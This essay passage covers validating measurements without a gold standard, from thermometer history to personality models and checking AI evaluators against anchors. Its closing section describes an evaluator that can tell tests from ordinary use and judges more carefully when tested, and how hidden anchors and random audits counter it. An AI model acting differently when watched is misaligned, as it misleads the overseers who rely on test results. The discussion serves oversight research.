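More complicated models allow for related errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about those errors all fitted the data well but gave different estimates of accuracy. Since we can't choose between the estimates by fit alone, we need to know how the tests work or have evidence from another source.

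### How people came to trust thermometers over their hands

Early users of thermometers had no reference standard except their own sense of hot and cold. The philosopher Hasok Chang uses the history of thermometers to explain how scientists can improve on a standard without already knowing the right answers. In the process he calls epistemic iteration, scientists start with a standard they know may be wrong, use it to learn more, and use what they learn to correct it.

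In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes the thermoscope, a glass tube with no numbers on it, in which liquid rises when it gets warmer. People first trusted it because it usually agreed with what they felt, but later they trusted it over their own sensations. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the thermoscope gives only one reading.

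The experiment shows a fault in sensation even if no one knows the water's true temperature. Self-report might have a similar fault. Suppose someone moves from a careless team to a very careful one and starts rating themselves as less conscientious, although they work as they did before. A model that judged their work the same way in both teams would have an advantage over self-report, but only if its score also changed when their work did, since even a broken thermometer can give consistent readings.

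According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, he also thinks a new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one but can contradict it in particular cases. We would have little reason to call a score "conscientiousness" if it had nothing to do with what people say about their own conscientiousness. On this account, a model's judgments must agree somewhat with self-report to qualify as a standard, but more agreement isn't always better.

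Numerical thermometers posed a harder problem. In an example from NYU's notes, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, but when the mercury one read 50°C, the alcohol one read 44°C and the water one read 26°C. To find out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature, scientists seemed to need a thermometer they already knew was right.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they should if the type is accurate. Two mercury thermometers made of different glass read 360.5°C and 354.0°C when an air thermometer read 350°C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers for high temperatures.

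Regnault's test can rule out an inconsistent instrument but can't prove that a consistent one is right, since two types of thermometer might each be consistent and still disagree. Granados Mateo (2026) explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault never proved that air gave the true temperature. Later theory and experiments supplied further support.

Some personality models would fail Regnault's test. When Hickman and colleagues trained models on self-reports, the extraversion scores barely agreed from one model to the next. Extraversion scores from the models trained on raters' judgments agreed much more closely, though shared stereotypes could explain why.

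Agreement between instruments is more convincing when they would go wrong for different reasons. Granados Mateo describes how Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a device that used the electrical effects of heat on metals. All gave about −40°C. None of them had a secure foundation, but such different devices were unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount.

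Chang also describes how the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods. According to NYU's notes, Chang thinks that each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. This agreement was still some evidence against Wedgwood's scale. A personality model that disagreed with self-reports, friends and work records would be in a similar position, and its developers would need to explain why all three were wrong.

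### A study of people on whom the model and self-report disagree

Researchers could use the fair umpire to test whether a model judges people's conscientiousness better than they judge their own. They would recruit people whose data the model's developers hadn't used and give them the same questionnaire twice, a few weeks apart. Averaging the two sets of answers would reduce the chance that the model did better only because people had answered some questions carelessly.

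The researchers would then rank everyone by self-report and, separately, by the model's score. They would select the people in the top third of one ranking and the bottom third of the other. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, about as many people will have high self-reports and low model scores as the reverse. Ranking also prevents the model from gaining an advantage by giving everyone high scores.

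The umpire should be something that neither the model nor the questionnaire used. For conscientiousness, it could be how often people hand in work late, according to their employer's records. Recorded daily behaviour, discussed earlier, is another option. Many convenient choices would favour one side:

| Possible umpire | Which source it would probably favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own diary of late work | Self-report | The same view of themselves may shape both |
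| Strangers' ratings of a video the model watched | The model | Both may react to the same voice or appearance |
| Another language model reading the same text | The model | The two models may share errors |
| Employer's records of late work | Neither, if the model had no access to them | The records come from a separate source |

Even the employer's records could be unfair. Nurses and software developers have different deadlines, and a model might infer someone's job from their writing. Comparing people who do the same job with similar workloads would reduce this problem.

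Before looking at the records, the researchers should publish their choice of model, questionnaire and cut-offs, and the outcome they will use to judge between the model and the questionnaire. They should also publish their prediction that people with high model scores and low self-reports will hand in less work late than people with the opposite pattern. Otherwise, with five traits and a dozen outcomes to choose from, they could find a combination on which the model did better by chance.

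To count how often each source was right, the researchers could next find the median rate of late work among all the people they had picked out. Each person on the side the model predicted would count for the model, and everyone else would count for self-report. Using the median avoids the mistake in the disease example, where the umpire favoured the old test because it was nearly always negative.

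When the measure used to settle disagreements is imperfect, even a clear advantage will look small. Suppose the model's scores correlate 0.75 with the trait, self-reports 0.65 and work records 0.60. The model's scores and self-reports correlate 0.50 with each other, and the errors in the records are unrelated to those in either. With normally distributed scores, about 9% of people would be in the two disagreement groups. The records would favour the model for only about 55% of them, and even a perfect measure of the trait would favour it for only about 61%.

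The researchers would need about 860 disagreements, and therefore roughly 9,200 people at the start, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from a coin toss. Wright and colleagues' study of language models had far fewer people, 160 or so. Comparing the groups' average lateness instead of counting wins would require fewer people. A large employer that already kept suitable records could run the study at a reasonable cost if its staff agreed.

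The researchers should also check some people who get similar scores from both sources. If people who score high on both hand in work late as often as people who score low on both, the records are probably a poor measure of conscientiousness, and the main result would be hard to interpret.

If the researchers have records for everyone, they can compare how well the model and self-report each correlate with those records, as in the three-source estimate. Selecting cases where the two disagree is most useful when the measure used to decide between them takes a lot of work, as with several days of recordings that someone has to code.

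### Traits without a pathology

Nobody can say for certain who has a hidden tuberculosis infection, but the bacterium is either present or it isn't. Doctors also know how people catch it and what may happen later. If one test better matches exposure and another better predicts later disease, doctors can investigate why.

Conscientious behavior may have no comparable underlying cause. Suppose the model better predicts late work, while self-report better predicts broken promises. If an underlying trait causes both, one of these outcomes may be a poor test of which measure is more accurate, and more research could show which outcome that is. If conscientiousness is only a summary of how people behave, there may be nothing more to discover about which measure is more accurate.

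Traits also don't progress to a distinctive illness that would confirm an earlier score, as an infection can progress to active tuberculosis. Low conscientiousness may lead to late work, low grades and early death, but these all have many other causes. Doctors can sometimes confirm a diagnosis by giving a treatment that works only for that disease, but there is no obvious equivalent for personality.

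Parts of medicine have the same difficulty. White, Barker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers develop diagnostic criteria for conditions that have no objective test or biological marker, and found no established guidance for doing so. Chang says psychiatrists invited him to speak because they worried that their diagnostic categories kept changing. Progress in personality research will probably be more like progress in psychiatry than in tuberculosis testing.

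Larroulet Philippi (2024), in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, argues that earthquakes are a closer parallel to psychological attributes than temperature is. Early earthquake scales combined effects such as panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression scale combines different symptoms. In 1935, Charles Richter instead defined an earthquake's size by how far it moved the needle of a particular instrument, after allowing for distance and other influences. He could then test this definition, for example by checking whether instruments in different places gave the same earthquake the same size after correcting for distance.

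Larroulet Philippi finds few programmes like Richter's in the human sciences, but he gives an example from the measurement of reading ability. Its developers specified what makes a text difficult, so researchers can test whether a student gets the same ability score from easy and hard texts. A personality model would need a similar account of how much, say, a job interview raises people's apparent conscientiousness. Researchers could then correct a person's interview score for that effect and check whether it matched the model's score from the same person's diary.

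## Checking AI evaluators that outperform their human labellers

AI developers use models to grade essays, compare chatbots' answers and check other models' work. They usually train or test these evaluators on human judgments. If an evaluator becomes better than the people who labelled the data, the labels can't show which of them is wrong when they disagree. The same problem arises when a model's judgment of a person conflicts with that person's questionnaire answers.

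Suppose labellers correctly judge whether an answer is acceptable 90% of the time, an evaluator does so 95% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 answers, they will disagree on 140. The evaluator will be right about 95 of these and the labellers about 45. But the evaluator will appear only 86% accurate when scored against the labels, much as a better diagnostic test can look worse than the old one.

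### Which errors a student model inherits

Researchers study this problem as *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than that supervisor. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it as a way to prepare for supervising models more capable than people. A weak model stood in for the human, and a stronger "student" model learned only from the weak model's predictions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) reports that a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

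Since those models were built, theorists have worked out more about when a student should improve on its supervisor. The central idea of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) is that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. For example, if recruiters rate recorded job interviews and the student reads only the transcripts, it can't copy a recruiter's bias against slow speech unless slow speakers also use different words. It can fully copy a bias against short words, because those appear in the transcripts.

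Like the models trained on questionnaires, the student also misses real differences that its material doesn't reveal. For a student that finds the best fit using a limited set of features,

gain from training = supervisor's error that the student filters out − real differences that the student can't represent

The gain is the supervisor's mean squared error minus the student's, and the two terms on the right are also mean squares.

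The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest error. A developer who picks the most accurate labellers may reject one whose large errors the student would have filtered out. Li and Cai leave the question of how often this happens with real labellers to later work.

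Limiting the student's training can also filter out the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe a 2025 result by Medvedev and colleagues in which a student outperforms its supervisor because training stops before the student has fully absorbed those errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi find that a student with the same capacity and training method as its supervisor can do better even when trained to completion. This happens only if the student sees a moderate number of the supervisor's labels, because it learns too little from too few and also learns the supervisor's noise if it sees too many.

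Additional labels can eventually remove the student's advantage when the supervisor is itself a trained model. Random errors in the supervisor's training data have become fixed mistakes, which it repeats whenever it sees the same input, so the student learns those mistakes more accurately as it gets more labels. People who are careless in a new way each time don't cause this problem, because their random errors cancel out over many labels, as described earlier. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found the same pattern. In other cases, the student's size limits its performance, and more labels help.

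### Two worlds with the same data

Burns and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could tell that their student models had improved. Li and Cai give an example in which, without the right answers, even unlimited data can't show whether a student is better than its supervisor.

The example is abstract, but recorded interviews make it easier to follow. Each applicant's wording is formal (*u* = 1) or informal (*u* = −1), their answers are long (*z* = 1) or short (*z* = −1), and their speech is fast (*v* = 1) or slow (*v* = −1). All combinations are equally common. Two recruiters act as supervisors and score everyone as follows:

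Recruiter 1 = 2*u* + *z* + *v*

Recruiter 2 = −2*u* + *z* − *v*

A student that reads transcripts can learn about wording and length but not speed. Trained on Recruiter 1's scores, it predicts 2*u* + *z*. The two worlds differ only in which applicants are actually good:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | ½*u* + *v* | −½*u* − *v* |
| Recruiter 1's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
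| Error of the student trained on Recruiter 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on Recruiter 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Best weights for Recruiters 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

In World A, Recruiter 1 is right about fast speakers, so the student loses information by ignoring speed. In World B, Recruiter 1 has it backwards, so ignoring speed makes the student more accurate. The company should use Recruiter 1's scores in World A and the student's in World B. But the recordings, both recruiters' scores and every student the company could train on them are identical in the two worlds, so any rule for choosing between Recruiter 1 and the student will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

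Comparing the recruiters with each other doesn't help, because it shows only how their errors differ. Both reward long answers equally, although length has nothing to do with the correct score in either world. Averaging their scores doesn't remove this shared error.

These recruiters are terrible, since giving everyone a score of zero would produce an error of only 1.25. With better recruiters, a company might reasonably think one of the worlds was much more likely, but it would be relying on a belief about the recruiters that the data can't confirm.

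### How many anchors a developer needs

To find out which world it is in, the company needs an anchor, a case whose correct answer doesn't depend on the labels under test. One exact anchor is enough in this example, such as an applicant who speaks fast and formally, whose correct score is 1.5 in World A and −1.5 in World B.

Real anchors contain errors too, so a developer needs more anchors. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how noisy the anchors are and how large a difference the developer wants to detect. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many anchors.

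In the opening example, the evaluator was right in 68% of its disagreements with the labellers. With correct answers for about 60 of those disagreements, a developer would have an 80% chance of showing that the evaluator was better. An evaluator that is only slightly better than its labellers is much harder to recognise. If the evaluator's accuracy were 92% instead of 95%, it would be right in only 56% of the disagreements, and the developer would need correct answers for about 525 of them to have the same chance.

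The number of anchors needed also depends on how many different unknown quantities they are used to estimate. Li and Cai simulated decisions about whether training on various supervisors would help. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 anchors were enough, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When each decision depended on a different quantity, the number of anchors needed rose with the number of decisions, from 175 to 749. The theory assumes a simple linear student and all the experiments used artificial data, so these figures can indicate which factors matter but not how many anchors a real evaluator would need.

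Anchors chosen at random may miss rare cases. If 1% of applicants use sign language, a random sample of 100 anchors has a 37% chance of including none of them. The evaluator could be useless for these applicants and still pass the test. A developer can avoid this by deliberately including some of these applicants, then weighting the results to reflect how common they are.

Anchors can also help a developer decide which labels to train on. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict when a weak model was right. The paper then applied this network to new sets of multiple-choice questions and trained a stronger model only on the weak model's answers that the network rated most trustworthy.

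| How the researchers chose the training answers | Stronger model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 73.8% |
| At random from the weak model's answers | 74.7% |
| Answers on which two weak models agreed | 76.7% |
| Answers the network rated most trustworthy | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

The weak model's own accuracy was only 43.1%. Choosing answers on which two models agreed helped a little, but learning from known answers helped much more. However, it would be harder to build such a network for judgments of people than for multiple-choice questions, whose right answers researchers can look up.

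### Which people the evaluator agrees with

An evaluator's agreement "with humans" can depend on which humans did the rating, though developers often report it as if it didn't. Narayanan (2026) tested this in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, using 1,600 summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do short tasks online) had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A language model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings but only 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

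The crowdworkers weren't answering at random. For coherence, the reliability of their average rating was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79, so correcting for unreliability would barely change the 0.04 correlation. The experts' ratings also barely correlated with the crowdworkers' (0.01 to 0.07). Larger models agreed more with the experts, but no model's average correlation with the crowdworkers exceeded 0.053.

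The two panels seem to have responded to different things. The experts' ratings depended partly on which computer system had written the summary. The crowdworkers' ratings hardly varied between systems but did vary between the original articles. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore nearly useless for finding the best system, however consistent they are.

This doesn't prove the experts were right. They could see one another's first scores before rating the summaries again, which may have brought their ratings closer together. The study also covers only one dataset. But it shows that an evaluator can look excellent or worthless depending on who supplied the labels, even when both groups are reliable.

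Agreement among several AI evaluators is also hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three senior law students and three language models from different companies rated GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each model's ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

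Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were consistent but weren't a valid substitute for people. I put less weight on the weak correlations than they do, because the students' average was a poor standard. The students gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to agree on, and 87% of their ratings were within a point of one another. If we treat 0.09 as the correlation between two students, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a model that perfectly matched what the students had in common would then correlate only about 0.48 with their average, so the best model's 0.33 is respectable.

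The models' agreement with one another could mean that they noticed real differences the students missed, or that they shared a mistaken idea of good legal reasoning. The models also didn't agree more than the students on every criterion. On conciseness, agreement was 0.08 among the models and 0.11 among the students.

### Labels that a word count can predict

A developer should also check how much the labels can reveal about an evaluator. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a measure called validation power:

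validation power = agreement people can reach with the labels − agreement a surface-only predictor can reach

A surface-only predictor uses features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and ignores whether an answer is any good. Suppose people can match 80% of the labels in a set of paired answers and a surface-only predictor can match 67%. The validation power is the difference, 13 percentage points. An evaluator that matches 75% is 25 points better than chance, which is 50%, but only 8 points better than the surface-only predictor.

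Chen and colleagues tested predictors that used only surface features on four public sets of paired answers, and the predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels. The match was highest on MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes between chatbots' answers. In another set, RewardBench, the designers had tried to stop evaluators from succeeding by choosing the longer answer. They overcorrected, so choosing the shorter answer was right for about 60% of the pairs.

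A high surface-only score doesn't always mean the labels are bad, because people may prefer longer answers for the extra useful information they contain. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the MT-Bench votes reflected this or a simple preference for length. Either way, agreement with those votes is weaker evidence that an evaluator can recognise a good answer.

Researchers also tested AI evaluators more directly by editing scientific claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, didn't change the meaning. Others made a claim go beyond its evidence, for example by deleting a word like "may". Human annotators, who didn't know which version had been edited, decided whether the claim had become stronger. Seven AI evaluators correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. Testing them only on harmless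 edits would have made them look very good.

Edits like these could provide easy checks on judgments of people. If a researcher changes "always meets deadlines" to "sometimes meets deadlines" in someone's reference, the evaluator should rate that person as less conscientious. The researcher can know this without knowing how conscientious the person is. Passing this test shows that the evaluator responds sensibly to the reference, though the reference may still be wrong about the person.

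### From proof checkers to judgments of people

How well a developer can check an evaluator depends largely on whether there is an impartial way to settle disagreements between the evaluator and human reviewers. Mathematics has the best one. A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so mathematicians don't have to decide whether to trust the AI or a human reviewer. They still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve, but that is usually far easier than checking the whole proof.

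Agreement between AI evaluators is a weak substitute for formal proof. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a test of AI on unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, warns that evaluators may share errors, so their agreement doesn't show how often they are wrong. It recommends further evidence such as formal proofs and reproduced calculations.

Physicists can often settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems with answers worked out by experts. The researchers initially thought GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several problems. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was right in each of these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

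An audit of older physics tests suggests that mistakes like these are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined 152 answers that graders had marked wrong in three tests drawn from public sources. Only four were the model's mistakes. The rest came from faulty questions, solutions or grading. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6). The official answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

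These corrections make a strong case that the models were often right when the answer key was wrong. But in these three tests, Ansari and colleagues rechecked only questions that the model seemed to fail every time, so they couldn't find cases where the model and the key gave the same wrong answer. Some of Chandra and colleagues' experts also used AI to help solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

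Forecasts can be scored against what later happens. If a model predicts a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the forecast can be scored without a meteorologist's opinion, although it takes many forecasts to tell good judgment from luck. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was good. In the human-rights study, the students rated GPT-5.4's reasoning almost the same on average when it predicted the court's decision correctly (4.27 out of 5) as when it predicted incorrectly (4.20).

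Later events can also be misleading if people acted to change them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, discuss child-welfare services that want to know how likely a child is to come to harm without help. Suppose the risk without help is 40% for a group of children, but social workers help all of them and halve it. The records will show harm in 20% of cases, so a model that correctly estimated 40% would look worse than one that estimated 20%. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by using only cases where nobody intervened, provided these are otherwise comparable.

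Many kinds of office work can be evaluated only by human judgment. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six recent models met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees.

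GPT-6 Astra did much better on the physics problems, and those results were easier to check. The physicists could find their own mistakes by redoing a calculation, but a research plan contains no calculation that would show whether it is good. Epoch AI's staff decided what counted as good work and may have preferred work that resembled their own, but they were well placed to say whether it met their needs because it was done for them. Success at physics calculations is therefore poor evidence that a model can plan research well, let alone judge other people's plans.

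Some judgments of people are also easier to check than others. Work records can show who misses deadlines, but researchers have nothing comparable for whether someone is considerate or easily hurt. An evaluator's accuracy about deadlines doesn't justify trusting it on those traits.

### A procedure for checking an evaluator

Suppose a company has trained an evaluator on recruiters' ratings of recorded interviews and thinks the evaluator now judges applicants' conscientiousness better than the recruiters do. The company should start by writing down what it means by conscientiousness and who supplied the ratings. "Finishes work on time without reminders, as rated by 12 recruiters who each watched the interview once" is much more useful than "human-level accuracy". Even with a clear definition, the recruiters may have rewarded fluent speech instead, so the company should also test how well a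 predictor that uses only surface features, such as fluency, can reproduce their ratings.

Next, the company needs anchors that it hasn't used for training. It could record interviews with new employees, hide the evaluator's scores from their managers, and compare the scores with records of late work a year later. It must also choose between versions of the evaluator using one set of anchors and measure the chosen version's accuracy on another. If it tests 20 versions on the same 100 anchors, and each has a true accuracy of 80%, the best will appear to be about 87% accurate by luck, assuming their errors are unrelated. Even with separate sets, the anchors include only people the company hired, and the records may contain mistakes.

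When the evaluator and the recruiters disagree and there are no records, the company could ask someone with new evidence, such as a former manager. That person shouldn't know which verdict came from the AI, so that they don't defer to it or reject it just because it is an AI's. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. The company should present both verdicts as plain scores, because the AI's writing style could reveal which verdict is its own. It should also include some cases where the evaluator and the recruiters agreed. This method still won't reveal mistakes that the former managers also make.

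Adding other evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of equally accurate evaluators correlate at 0.5, averaging any number of them will be no more accurate than averaging two whose errors are uncorrelated. Models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. The company can use its anchors to measure how often the evaluators are wrong about the same people, but a few anchors will give only a rough estimate. A former colleague who has seen the applicant at work may add more than another model that watches the same video.

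The company should then trust the evaluator only for the kinds of people, questions and decisions it has tested. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their method for choosing trustworthy labels worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but less well when the format changed. A company that has tested its evaluator on sales staff would need new anchors before using it on nurses. It would also need to repeat the test from time to time, because applicants may learn what the evaluator rewards even if the job and questions stay the same.

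All of these checks assume that the evaluator behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that can tell the two apart, perhaps because its training included many similar tests, may judge more carefully in tests. Its results on the anchors would then overstate its accuracy in ordinary use. The company can make tests harder to detect by mixing anchors into the evaluator's ordinary work, in the same format and with nothing to mark them. It can also pick real decisions at random after the evaluator has made them and investigate whether they were right.

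These precautions may fail if the anchors share a feature the company hasn't noticed, such as older dates or cleaner recordings. Random checks of real decisions avoid that problem, but they can miss rare failures. If the evaluator goes badly wrong in one case in 1,000, checking 300 decisions has only a 26% chance of including such a case. To have a 95% chance, the company would need to check about 3,000.
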